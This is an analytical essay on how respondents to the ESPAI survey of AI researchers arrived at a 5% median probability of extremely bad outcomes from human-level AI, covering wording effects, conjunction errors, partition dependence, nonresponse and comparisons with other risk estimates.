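The timing answers do identify some people who were nearly sure that HLMI would come. Among the 837 respondents asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years, Adamczewski found that the 85th-percentile answer was 95%, so about 15% of them, or roughly 125 people, gave 95% or more. Probably about half of those 125 received the any-cause question.

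If one of these people answered the impact question with 5%, the highest consistent answer to the any-cause question would be 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 100%, or 9.75%, and only if AI caused a catastrophe in every future without HLMI. An answer of 10% or more would show that the person had dropped the assumption, changed their mind or counted different outcomes. The test is imperfect because respondents gave their timing answers on the assumption that nothing seriously disrupts science, so these people's overall confidence in HLMI may be somewhat below 95%.

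It would also be useful to know how many respondents gave the same number twice. A researcher may have a single figure in mind for "AI goes terribly wrong" and give it whenever the subject comes up. A commenter on a blog post about the survey goes further, suggesting that the answers mostly express an "emotional affiliation" with one side of the debate about AI. If so, respondents who doubt that HLMI will arrive should be as likely to repeat their number as those who are confident it will. If respondents were reasoning about the condition, the doubters' two answers should differ more than the believers' do.

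### Why loss of control had a higher median

The median answer was 10% on the loss-of-control question and 5% on the broader any-cause question. This looks like the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them. *From is to ought, and back* gives a medical example. Most physicians judge that a patient with a blood clot in the lung is more likely to have both shortness of breath and weakness on one side of the body than to have the weakness. Every patient with both symptoms has the weakness, so having both can't be more likely.

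Such mistakes are common when people judge one-off events. In an experiment in *The Probabilities of Unique Events*, 39 people estimated the chance of each of two events and the chance that both would happen. Their estimates broke the rules of probability on 56% of trials, and every participant broke them at least once. Participants made these errors more often when they had to estimate the chance of both events first. Respondents who got the loss-of-control question were in a similar position, because they had not been asked about extinction from AI in general and so had no earlier estimate to stay below.

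Respondents may instead have misunderstood the question. *From is to ought, and back* notes that some researchers think participants in these experiments hear "x and y" as "y, assuming that x". AI Impacts asked for the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing human extinction" or similar disempowerment. A hurried reader could assume this inability and estimate only how likely it is to end in extinction.

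Suppose a researcher sees a 30% chance that humans lose control of AI, and a 10% chance of extinction if they do. The correct answer to the loss-of-control question is 0.3 × 10%, or 3%, but a researcher who read it hurriedly and assumed that control had already been lost would answer 10%. If misuse of AI adds another 2 percentage points, the same researcher would answer 5% to the any-cause question. The answers of 10% and 5% equal the two medians, and they come from one consistent set of beliefs. This mistake would be the opposite of forgetting about HLMI, because it adds an assumption that isn't in the question.

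Chance and rounding could also be responsible. In 2023, 51% of 661 people gave 10% or more on the loss-of-control question, and 47% of 1,321 did on the any-cause question. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.483 × 0.517 × (1/661 + 1/1,321)) ≈ 2.4 percentage points,

where 0.483 is the share in both groups together. A gap of four points or more would turn up by chance about one time in eleven. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, points out that almost nobody answers 7%, and puts the "real" median at around 8%.

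But chance is less likely to explain the gap between the averages, which were 19.4% for loss of control and 16.2% for any cause. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the standard error of the difference is about 1.2 points, and a gap of 3.2 points would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. So the wording probably raised answers by a few points on average, and rounding made this increase look like a doubling.

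### Is "every task" taken literally?

People who keep the assumption in mind can still misunderstand it. The dates respondents gave suggest that many pictured machines that could not do every task.

The main evidence is the gap between HLMI and FAOL, which has appeared in every round with published results. Grace and colleagues give these dates for a 50% chance:

| Round | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
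| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The gap between HLMI and FAOL appears in the raw 2023 answers, which Adamczewski tabulated, so it isn't a product of the curves that AI Impacts fitted to them. The median answer gave HLMI a 30% chance within 20 years, but FAOL only 2%. The medians were 50% for HLMI within 40 years and 10% for FAOL within 50 years. If respondents had taken the definitions literally, the two sets of answers should have been much closer.

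Thezvi writes that the contrast "makes no sense" and recommends treating the FAOL date as mostly meaningless. He suggests that respondents might expect humans to keep AI out of at least one occupation. AI Impacts told both groups to think about feasibility, not adoption, so people who reasoned this way ignored an instruction. That would be an easy mistake, because the word "occupation" brings to mind employers, licences and trade unions, while "task" sounds like something a lab would test.

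The disruption clause explains little of the gap. The questions about particular jobs, which Grace and colleagues also mention as a possible cause, may have mattered more. The FAOL group had just thought about the hardest job to automate, so they may have taken "all occupations" more seriously than the other group took "every task". If so, the HLMI group read its question loosely, and the FAOL group's late dates reflect a more literal reading.

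The survey's other forecasts also suggest that respondents didn't read "every task" literally. On Grace and colleagues' chart of 50% dates, HLMI comes before the automation of surgeons and AI researchers, and before machines can solve a famous open problem in mathematics. The difference between tasks and occupations can't explain the last result, because solving such a problem is a task. Different people answered these questions, but anyone who read "every task" literally should have dated HLMI no earlier than the hardest task they could think of.

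The answers about life after HLMI are also surprisingly moderate. In 2023, respondents gave an average probability of 21% to HLMI having a "more or less neutral" impact. Thezvi finds this absurd, because he can't see how machines that outdo people at everything could leave the world much the same. But the "overall impact" can also be neutral if huge benefits and huge harms cancel out. He also objects to the median 10% chance that machines become vastly better than humans within two years of HLMI, since he thinks HLMI would be vastly better from the start. This objection is weaker, because the definition of HLMI includes machines that beat people by a small margin.

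If respondents pictured a system that does most office work well, their 5% estimate applies to that system. The risk from machines that can do every task could be higher, since such machines could run factories, laboratories and armies without human help. The survey doesn't show how much higher, but AI Impacts could find out by asking some respondents to list a few things HLMI could do before they rate its impact, and comparing their answers with those of respondents who made no list.

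### How people read "if"

When psychologists ask people how likely it is that "if p, then q", some give the probability that p and q are both true instead of the probability of q given p. This mistake would directly affect answers to the impact question.

Imagine a bag of ten chips. One is square and black, three are square and white, three are round and black, and three are round and white. Somebody draws a chip at random. How likely is it that if the chip is square, it is black? There are three possible answers:

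- The conditional probability is 25%, because one of the four square chips is black.
- The conjunctive probability is 10%, because one of the ten chips is both square and black.
- The probability of the "material conditional" is 70%. In elementary logic, "if square, then black" is false only for a square chip that isn't black, and seven of the ten chips pass that test.

Evans, Handley and Over (2003) ran three experiments of this kind in *Conditionals and conditional probability*. They told participants how common each of the four combinations was and asked for the probability of the "if" statement. The results ruled out the material conditional. Half of the participants used the conditional probability, and most of the others used the conjunctive probability.

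Other experiments have found fewer conjunctive answers. *Understanding Conditionals in the East* describes a 2010 experiment by Politzer and colleagues in which more than 60% of participants gave the conditional probability and about 15% the conjunctive one. Participants also judged cases where the "if" part was false, such as when somebody drew a round chip. In those cases, 28% said the statement "if square, then black" was false, but only 10% said a bet on it was lost, and more than half said the bet was neither won nor lost. An answer to the impact question should work like such a bet, in that futures without HLMI count neither for nor against it.

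*The probability of conditionals* (Over and Evans, 2003) explains both kinds of answer with a two-stage version of the Ramsey test, in which a person supposes that p is true and then judges how likely q is. Someone who thinks of the square black chips but forgets to compare them with the other square chips ends up with the conjunctive probability.

People who make this mistake seem to differ from those who don't. In *Thinking about conditionals*, Evans, Handley and colleagues gave 120 people three tasks to test whether the two groups process "if" differently and whether any difference is linked to general intelligence. According to *People Like Logical Truth*, conjunctive answers are typical of young children and become less common with age, and researchers have attributed them to shallow processing and lower cognitive ability. AI researchers use conditional probabilities in their work, so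 they should make the mistake less often than most people, at least when they take their time.

The shares from these experiments are probably too high for the impact question for another reason. *Understanding Conditionals in the East* reports that conjunctive answers don't appear at all for everyday statements, such as one about what follows if global warming continues. They come from experiments with artificial sets of objects, which people can count. The arrival of HLMI is much more like global warming than like those sets of objects.

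AI Impacts told people to assume that HLMI will exist and then asked about its impact, rather than asking them to rate an "if" statement. Zhao and colleagues (2009), who studied how people estimate conditional probabilities when they can't count cases, treat this as separate from how people understand "if". Being told to assume something makes it harder to overlook, but people may still forget it while they fill in five blanks.

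### What a conjunctive reading would do to the 5%

The conjunctive probability is the conditional probability multiplied by the chance that HLMI comes:

P(H and B) = P(H) × P(B | H).

If a researcher who gives HLMI a 50% chance answers 5% but means P(H and B), their conditional probability is 5% / 0.5, or 10%. At a 20% chance of HLMI it would be 25%, and at 90% it would be 5.6%. Answering this way understates the conditional risk, especially for people who doubt that HLMI will come.

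This mistake would affect the survey's averages less than it affects individual answers, because only some respondents would make it. Suppose 15% did, as in the experiment by Politzer and colleagues, and that they gave HLMI a 50% chance but otherwise held the same views as everyone else. Their answers would be half as large as they should be, which would lower the overall mean by 7.5%. Correcting for this would raise the 2023 mean from 9% to about 9.7%. If half of all respondents made the mistake, the corrected mean would be 12%.

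The five options on the impact question also make the mistake harder to sustain. A researcher who gives HLMI a 50% chance and answers conjunctively has only 50% to divide among its possible impacts, but the answers must add up to 100%. The researcher could scale the answers up, which would turn them back into conditional probabilities, or assign the other 50% to futures without HLMI, most naturally under "more or less neutral".

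The median answer for "more or less neutral" in 2023 was 20%. Even if a respondent gave that answer and used all of it for futures without HLMI, they would be giving HLMI an 80% chance, and a stated 5% would mean a conditional probability of 6.25%. Anyone who gave HLMI a 50% chance and made the same mistake would have had to put at least 50% on "more or less neutral". The public data would show how many respondents put that much on it.

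Most respondents who named dates also seem too confident in HLMI for the mistake to matter much. AI Impacts asked them for the number of years until HLMI had a 90% chance of existing, and the 85th-percentile answer was 100 years, according to Adamczewski. So at least 85% of the people whose answers he analyzed gave HLMI a 90% chance or better within a century, assuming that science continues undisrupted. If one of them gave 5% as the chance that HLMI arrives and extinction follows, the chance of extinction given HLMI would be at most 5.6%, before allowing for disruption to science. However, they may have felt pushed to name a year, and the other half of the HLMI group, who gave probabilities for fixed years, expected HLMI much later.

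### Respondents who think HLMI is impossible

The assumption is hardest to accept for people who are sure that HLMI will never exist. They could imagine HLMI anyway, or they could answer, without saying so, about a weaker kind of AI that they consider possible. If they instead gave the probability that HLMI will exist and have an extremely bad impact, they would answer 0%.

The averages in the timing data suggest that few respondents reject HLMI altogether. Grace and colleagues counted each answer of "never" as 100 million years. Among the 875 people who named years for fixed probabilities, the mean time until HLMI had a 90% chance was about 457,000 years in Adamczewski's table. Four answers of "never" are enough to produce this mean (4 × 100,000,000 / 875). The mean for a 50% chance was 1,310 years, which is too low to include even one "never". Some people who reject HLMI may have skipped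 the question or entered a very large number instead, but there can't have been enough of them to move the median of the impact question.

They are therefore unlikely to make up much of the quarter of respondents to AI Impacts' 2022 survey who gave an extremely bad outcome no chance. Someone who accepts the assumption and is optimistic about HLMI would give the same answer. The other four options could help distinguish optimists from people who refused to imagine HLMI, because optimists would put most of the 100% on good outcomes, while those who refused would probably put nearly all of it on "more or less neutral".

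## How far do the answer format and the averaging shape the 5% figure?

A researcher who accepts the assumption and pictures HLMI correctly still has to turn a vague opinion into a number, and AI Impacts then has to combine thousands of these numbers into one. Asking respondents to divide 100% among five options probably raises low probabilities. Because respondents favor round numbers, the median can stay at 5% even when their opinions change considerably.

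### The pull toward equal shares

When people divide 100% among listed options, their answers tend to drift toward equal shares. Psychologists call this partition dependence, because the answers depend on how the question divides up the possibilities. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Fox and Clemen suggest that people start by giving every option the same probability (the ignorance prior), then adjust too little for what they know.

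Fox and Clemen found this bias in five studies. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even top experts in decision analysis showed it. Earlier researchers had seen a similar pattern when people judged the possible causes of a breakdown. Those researchers thought that listing a cause might bring it to mind, that people might be unsure what each category covered, or that people might be guessing what the experimenter wanted. Fox and Clemen showed that these possibilities don't fully explain the bias.

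Even a hint in a question's wording can pull answers toward equal shares. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (2025) describes a repeat, with 603 Americans, of experiments that Fox and Rottenstreich published in 2003. Half the participants read questions that suggested two possibilities, such as whether Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week. The other half read versions that suggested many, such as which day would be the hottest. Dividing the probability equally among the possibilities would give Sunday 50% in the first version and 14% in the second.

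| Event | Equal share, two possibilities | Equal share, many possibilities | Median answer, two | Median answer, many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 50% | 14% | 23.75% | 15% |
| Michigan wins a scoring title contested by seven teams | 50% | 14% | 20% | 15% |
| IBM rises more than the other 29 stocks in an index | 50% | 3% | 10% | 5% |
| The hottest day is a weekday | 50% | 71% | 60% | 71% |
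| A job applicant gets one of 10 offers for 100 applicants | 50% | 10% | 70% | 50% |

All five medians differ in the direction that partition dependence predicts, although the IBM difference could be due to chance. The effects were generally smaller than in 2003. The job question is the closest to the ESPAI survey because participants could reason from part of a recommendation letter about the applicant. The wording still moved the median by 20 percentage points.

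### What five options do to a small probability

The impact question explicitly lists five options, so an equal split would give each one 20%. Because 5% is well below that, any tendency for respondents to split their probability evenly would have raised the figure.

*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (2008) offers a simple model of the bias, in which a stated probability is a mixture of the person's underlying judgment and a prior that treats the options alike. With w for the weight on equal shares and n for the number of options, this can be written as

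stated probability = w × (100% / n) + (1 − w) × underlying probability.

If someone answers 5% when there are five options, a 10% weight on the equal share implies an underlying probability of 3.3%, because 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 3.3% = 5%. A weight of 20% implies 1.25%, and a weight of 25% implies zero. The weight can't be any higher, because the equal share alone would then contribute more than 5%. In this model, people who answer 0% give the equal share no weight. A quarter of respondents answered 0% in 2022, so the bias can't have been strong for everyone.

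The same beliefs would have produced a different figure if AI Impacts had listed different options. If it had replaced "extremely bad" with extinction, permanent disempowerment and other extremely bad outcomes, there would have been seven options, and equal shares would have given those three a total of 43%. A person who put 10% weight on equal shares and had an underlying probability of 3.3% would then have given them 0.1 × 43% + 0.9 × 3.3%, or 7.3%, instead of 5%. To avoid this, AI Impacts could ask for the total first and then have respondents split it.

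Partition dependence might also help explain why the 2023 mean was 9% on the impact question but 16.2% on the any-cause question. The any-cause question asks for a single probability, so the natural possibilities are that the outcome happens or that it doesn't, and an equal share is 50%. The person in the example would answer 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 3.3%, or about 8%.

The two equal shares are 30 points apart, so the bias would explain the whole 7.2-point gap only if respondents gave the equal share an average weight of 24% (0.24 × 30 = 7.2). If everyone gave it that weight, nobody would answer the any-cause question with less than 12%, but the median answer was 5%. A minority could produce the same means without moving the medians if 24% of respondents had no real opinion and simply gave equal shares, answering 20% on the impact question and 50% on the any-cause question. However, only 38% of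 respondents gave 10% or more on the impact question, and it seems unlikely that nearly two-thirds of them were splitting evenly. The bias therefore probably explains only part of the gap.

The means for the other four options in 2023 were between 18% and 29%. That could also reflect a pull toward equal shares of 20%, but a mix of confident optimists and confident pessimists would produce similar averages even if none of them gave equal shares. A better test would randomly assign respondents different numbers of options and compare the groups' totals for "extremely bad".

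### Percentages or odds

Very small probabilities are awkward to write as percentages, so the answer format could greatly affect the results. Alongside a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, Karger and colleagues (2023) surveyed college graduates about the risk of extinction from AI. In one version of the survey, participants first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Grace and colleagues report that changing the format lowered the answers by a factor of almost a million. A drop of that size would turn 5% into roughly 1 in 20 million.

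In the FAQ from AI Impacts, Grace gives several reasons to doubt that respondents who wrote 5% meant something tiny:

- Someone who thinks the chance is 0.0001% and wants to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%.
- Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if those answers were also attempts to write minuscule numbers.
- As far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once, and the lower answers may not be any more reliable than the higher ones.
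- People who have thought a lot about advanced AI have had more chances to compare it with other unlikely events, but they don't give lower numbers.

The first two points are convincing if respondents already had a probability in mind and had trouble writing it down, but weaker if they had only a vague sense that a catastrophe was "unlikely but possible" and came up with a number on the spot. Such a person might write 5% when asked for a percentage and 1 in 100,000 when asked for odds, without feeling that either was wrong.

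Surveys of the American public suggest that many people's opinions are this vague. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* reports that an estimated 66% of people called extinction from AI "not at all likely" when choosing from a scale of verbal labels. In a later survey that asked for a percentage, the median was 15%, so at least half of people answered 15% or more. If opinions hadn't changed in between, at least 16% of the public would have both called extinction "not at all likely" and given it a chance that high. The comparison is rough because the surveys may have asked about different time periods. Rethink Priorities adds that the most common answer in the later survey was only about 1%.

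AI researchers use probabilities in their work, so the format should affect them less. Commenting in a personal capacity on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's experts because most of them already had considered views. Such views are less common among ESPAI respondents, only about 10% of whom said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

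Even if the effect were a sixth as strong among AI researchers, measured in orders of magnitude, their median would fall from 5% to about 0.5%.

The experiment also changed the format and the examples at the same time, and one reader of the announcement proposed testing them separately. Some participants would see very unlikely events written as percentages, such as a 0.00001% chance that a random newborn becomes US president. Others would see common events written as odds, such as a 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five. The low answers should appear in the first group if the examples caused them, and in the second if the odds format did. No replication with AI researchers appears to have been published, so the size of the effect on the survey's 5% is unknown.

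### Why the median stays at 5%

In 2023, 58% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, and 38% put it at 10% or more. So 20% gave at least 5% but less than 10%, and most of these presumably wrote exactly 5%. Their answers run from about the 42nd percentile to the 62nd, so the middle answer could shift several percentile points in either direction and still be 5%.

That makes the median a poor measure of change. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave 10% or more. If just over two more in every hundred had done so, the median would have been 10%, and journalists could have reported in 2024 that researchers' fears had halved.

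The same clustering makes the median less sensitive to small errors. AI Impacts considers a worst case for the extinction questions, in which the least concerned 5% of respondents dropped out before the end and another 5% skipped the question. The true median would then be the 45th percentile of the published data, which is still 5%.

The mean is less stable than the median. According to AI Impacts, the share of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 50% rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. Those respondents contributed at least 4.5 percentage points (0.09 × 50%) to the 2022 mean of 14%.

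Which average to use depends on what the reader wants to know. The median is the middle researcher's answer. The mean, 9% in 2023, suits someone who wants a single estimate and trusts every respondent equally. If that person picked a respondent at random and adopted their probability, the overall chance of an extremely bad outcome would equal the mean.

Grace and colleagues note that averages of many noisy predictions can be fairly accurate even when the individual predictions aren't. Averaging works when some people guess too high and others too low, but it doesn't remove a bias that pushes most people the same way, as partition dependence would. With 2,704 answers, the averages are precise estimates of what respondents wrote, but a large sample can't correct for the effect of the answer format.

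### Why medians can't be multiplied

Suppose AI Impacts had also asked for P(H), the probability that HLMI will ever exist. Multiplying the median P(H) by the median answer to the impact question could give a badly wrong estimate of the typical researcher's probability that HLMI comes and has an extremely bad impact, as an example with three invented respondents shows.

| | P(H) | P(B given H) | Product |
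|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |
| Hugo | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Ines | 20% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Median of the column | 50% | 5% | 4.5% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 50% × 5%, or 2.5%, but the median of the three products is 4.5%. The calculation fails because the medians come from different people, Hugo for whether HLMI will come and Gita for how dangerous it would be.

Now suppose Gita and Ines swap their risk answers. Gita gives HLMI a 90% chance and puts the risk at 1%, while Ines gives HLMI a 20% chance and puts the risk at 5%. Hugo's answers don't change. The products are now 0.9%, 10% and 1%, so their median is 1%. The medians of the two columns are still 50% and 5%, so the same two medians can go with a median product of either 4.5% or 1%.

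Means have a similar problem, though it is easier to describe:

mean of the products = product of the means + covariance.

The covariance is positive if people who think HLMI is more likely also tend to think it more dangerous, and negative if they tend to think it safer. In the table, the mean of P(H) is 53.3% and the mean risk is 8.7%, so the product of the means is 4.6%. The mean of the products is 4.9%, and the difference is the covariance. After the swap, the mean of the products is 4.0%.

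The only reliable method is to multiply each person's own two answers and then take the average.

### Who took part

The 2023 survey's response rate of 15% is not unusual. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but the predicted rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was only about 10%. A low response rate biases the result only if the people who didn't respond have different opinions from those who did.

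The difference wouldn't have to be very large to lower the median. Among respondents, 42% gave an extremely bad outcome less than 5%. If slightly more than 51% of non-respondents would have done the same, the share for everyone AI Impacts reached would be

0.15 × 42% + 0.85 × 51.4% = 50%,

and the median would be on the point of dropping below 5%. Bringing it down to zero would take a much bigger difference. If a quarter of respondents gave 0%, as in 2022, more than half of the non-respondents would have to do so.

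AI Impacts used public information about careers to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. The share who worked in industry was 61% as large among respondents as among non-respondents, and the share of women was 66% as large. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the people contacted overall.

These imbalances probably have little effect on the 5%. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both industry and academia. Women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but made up only about a tenth of either sample. Among respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave 5% or more, almost the same as in the full sample. The main exception is people who had worked in their field for 20 years or more. Only 48% of them gave 5% or more, so their median was below 5%.

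Public records can't show whether people with the same kind of career didn't respond because of their opinions. The invitation didn't mention risk, but it named some of the organizers and linked to earlier surveys. AI Impacts tried different affiliations and logos on its 2022 invitations and saw no systematic effect on response rates, though this wasn't a careful experiment. In 2024 it provided a link where people who declined could explain why. Only 12 did, and 2 of them cited consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as drawing attention away from other problems and toward long-term risks.

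Another 492 people opened the 2023 survey and left without answering anything. If all of them would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, adding them to the 2,704 people who answered the impact question would raise the share below 5% from 42% to 51%, just enough to bring the median below 5%. This assumption is extreme because they could see only the first three pages, and human extinction first came up on the third.

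### People who had thought little about the subject

People who worry about AI may be especially keen to take a survey about it. AI Impacts checked whether they produced the 5% by looking at respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Its examples of these answers were "I can't remember thinking about this" and "It has come up in conversation a few times". Such people are unlikely to have taken part out of concern about extinction. Their median across the extinction questions was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

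This is good evidence that worried volunteers did not produce the 5% figure. It is weaker evidence against the opposite bias, in which people who find the subject silly decline to take part, because removing the worried respondents doesn't bring back the dismissive ones. It also doesn't make the 5% more accurate. People who have hardly thought about a question are the most likely to make up a number on the spot, so their answers may depend more on the format.

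Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" had a higher median of 9% on the extinction questions. Grace and colleagues point out that this is hard to interpret. Thinking about the subject may have convinced people that the risk is high, or people may have thought about it because they were already worried.

Two tables in the journal article's appendix contradict each other on how these groups differ on the impact question. One reports the share of each group that gave an outcome a probability above 10%, and the other reports the medians.

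| | Had thought little | Had thought a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Gave "extremely good" more than 10% | 68% | 41% |
| Median for "extremely good" | 10% | 15% |
| Gave "extremely bad" more than 10% | 34% | 71% |
| Median for "extremely bad" | 5% | 5% |

A group's median can't be 5% if 71% of the group gave more than 10%, and it can't be 15% if only 41% did.

The 71% is also hard to reconcile with the full sample. According to the article, the first group had 621 people and the second had 1,113. If 34% of the first group and 71% of the second gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, that would be about 1,001 people. But only about 1,028 of all 2,704 respondents (38%) gave it at least a 10% chance. So at most about 27 of the roughly 970 other respondents (3%) could have given it more than 10%, although most of them had presumably thought about the subject a moderate amount.

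The 41% and the 71% were most likely swapped. If 41% of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome a high probability, a median of 5% is possible. The share among the other 970 people would then be about 37%, between the figures for the two groups. The 68% also fits its median of 10% if "more than 10%" means "10% or more". The article treats those two phrases as equivalent when it describes the extinction questions.

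With the two figures swapped, people who had thought a lot about AI would be only slightly more likely than the others to give an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 10% (41% against 34%), and about as likely to give an extremely good outcome that probability (71% against 68%). Until someone checks the table against the public data, the 71% isn't reliable evidence that researchers who have studied the question are far more worried.

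## Which other estimates can be compared with the 5% figure?

Hardly anyone outside AI Impacts has asked exactly the question that produced the 5%. Other estimates differ in what people assumed, which outcome they rated, whether there was a deadline, or who answered, and most differ in several of these ways. A gap between two figures shows a difference of opinion only if it remains after adjusting for the assumption, the outcome and the deadline.

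Two surveys give estimates that are nearly comparable with the 5% figure. Müller and Bostrom polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2019 (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). Both teams told respondents to assume that HLMI would exist, but defined it less strictly than AI Impacts does.

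Other estimates don't assume HLMI. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* summarizes the tournament's results. Karger and colleagues ran the "1 in X" experiment alongside the tournament. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees a similar question, and 59 agreed to share their answers publicly. Several AI researchers also gave their own estimates in the autumn of 2026.

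| Who was asked | When | What was assumed | Outcome | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,704 AI researchers (ESPAI impact question) | 2023 | HLMI will exist | "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | None | Median 5%, mean 9% |
| 655 AI researchers (ESPAI 100-year question) | 2023 | Nothing | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 2123 | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| Four groups of AI experts, 170 answers | 2012–13 | A weaker HLMI will exist | "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" | None | Mean 18% |
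| 373 machine-learning researchers | 2019–20 | HLMI will exist (a weaker kind for most) | "Extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" | None | Median 2%, mean 7% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Nothing | Extinction from AI | 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Nothing | Extinction from AI | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Over 4,000 AI researchers | Published 2025 | Nothing | Whatever worried them most | None | 3% prioritized existential risks; no probabilities |
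| 59 summit attendees | February 2026 | Nothing | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| 272 AI experts | Published 2026 | Business as usual | E.g. over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2030 | Over 10% for each of 18 risks out of 24 |
| 241 language models | Published 2026 | Nothing | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | None | About 10% |
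| An Anthropic safety researcher | September 2026 | Nothing | AI kills all humans | 10 years | Over 10% |
| Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind | October 2026 | Nothing | AI kills humanity | 10 years | One in three |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | 2026 | Nothing stated | Human extinction | None stated | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams of OpenAI | September 2026 | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | Human extinction | 3 years | 70% |

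### Where the question came from

Before the ESPAI, Müller and Bostrom asked experts to assume that HLMI "will at some point exist" and to divide 100% among five kinds of impact. They attached the disruption clause only to their question about dates, as AI Impacts did later.

They defined HLMI as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. A machine could meet this definition and still be expensive, and useless in a large minority of jobs. The worst option was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The words in brackets define the outcome rather than give an example of it, because there is no "e.g." before them.

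Respondents gave that outcome an average probability of 18%. This is a mean, so it should be compared with the ESPAI's 2023 mean of 9% rather than its median of 5%. It is still twice as high, but the mix of respondents can explain the difference. People who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, gave 24%, and people from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI gave 18%. Members of a Greek association of AI researchers gave 6%, and a group of the most-cited authors in AI gave 8%.

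The Greek researchers and the most-cited authors resemble ESPAI respondents more than the conference-goers do. These two groups gave 26 and 29 answers respectively, and their weighted average is about 7%. The other 115 of the 170 answers came from the conference-goers, who had attended events that at least one of the survey's two authors had organized or hosted.

The poll also gives some evidence about P(H), which the ESPAI doesn't measure. When Müller and Bostrom asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 90% chance of existing, 16.5% of respondents ticked "never", compared with 4.1% for a 50% chance. So more than four-fifths gave HLMI at least a 90% chance of existing eventually, assuming nothing seriously disrupts science. For most of these people, the conditional and unconditional risks would be nearly the same.

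That share may be too high, because people who think HLMI is impossible had less reason to take part. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for his criticism of AI, refused to answer the questionnaire and called it biased. AI Impacts also defines HLMI more strictly, which makes it harder to build, so confidence that it will ever exist should be somewhat lower.

### The ESPAI and the 2019 survey

Zhang and colleagues contacted everyone who had published at ICML or NeurIPS in 2018 and recontacted the people who had taken AI Impacts' 2016 survey. Their impact question was worded almost identically to AI Impacts', but the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in every AI Impacts round. The figure is therefore less constant than AI Impacts' results alone suggest.

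Both questions are conditional and neither has a deadline, so they can be compared without adjusting for P(H) or for time. But most of the 2019 respondents were asked about weaker machines. Their survey defined HLMI as existing when machines can do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Such machines could cost more than people and fail at up to a tenth of the tasks.

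Weaker machines sound less dangerous, but respondents had to judge their long-run impact, which includes whatever they lead to. Suppose a researcher puts the risk at 5% if HLMI in AI Impacts' strict sense follows the weaker machines, and at 1% if it never does. This researcher would answer 2% only if the strict kind followed a quarter of the time:

0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%.

Experts have tended to expect more progress than that. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, which also used a weak definition of HLMI, the median estimate was a 75% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of HLMI. If the strict kind of HLMI followed the weak kind 75% of the time, the researcher would answer 4%, so the definition probably explains only part of the gap.

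Zhang and colleagues could test this more directly, because they showed the people from the 2016 survey AI Impacts' original definition. They found no significant difference between the two groups in the impact people expected, scored from −2 (extremely bad) to 2 (extremely good). But moving three percentage points from "extremely bad" to "more or less neutral" raises the score by only 0.06, and at most 84 people saw the original definition. The definition could therefore have lowered the answers for "extremely bad" without producing a significant difference.

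The medians also exaggerate the difference in opinion. In the 2023 ESPAI, 42% of respondents gave less than 5%. If eight more in every hundred had given very low answers, the median could have been 2% there too. A difference of eight points is unlikely to be chance, since the standard error is about 2.8 points, but the means of 7% and 9% are fairly close, so the 2019 respondents were probably only a little less worried.

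### The ESPAI and the forecasting tournament

The tournament's figures of 3% and 0.38% differ from the 5% figure in three ways that tend to make them lower. The forecasters had to allow for the possibility that HLMI never comes, could count only literal extinction, and could count it only if it happened by 2100.

Take a researcher who answers the impact question with 5% and gives HLMI a 90% chance of ever existing. Suppose half of the extremely bad outcomes this person imagines are literal extinction, and 80% of those extinctions come before 2100. Ignoring the danger from weaker AI, the researcher's answer in the tournament would be

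0.9 × 5% × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.8%.

This person agrees with the median ESPAI respondent but would look more optimistic than the tournament's AI experts. If only 11% of the extremely bad outcomes were literal extinction, this person's answer would be 0.4%, about the same as the superforecasters' median. The 5% is consistent with either answer.

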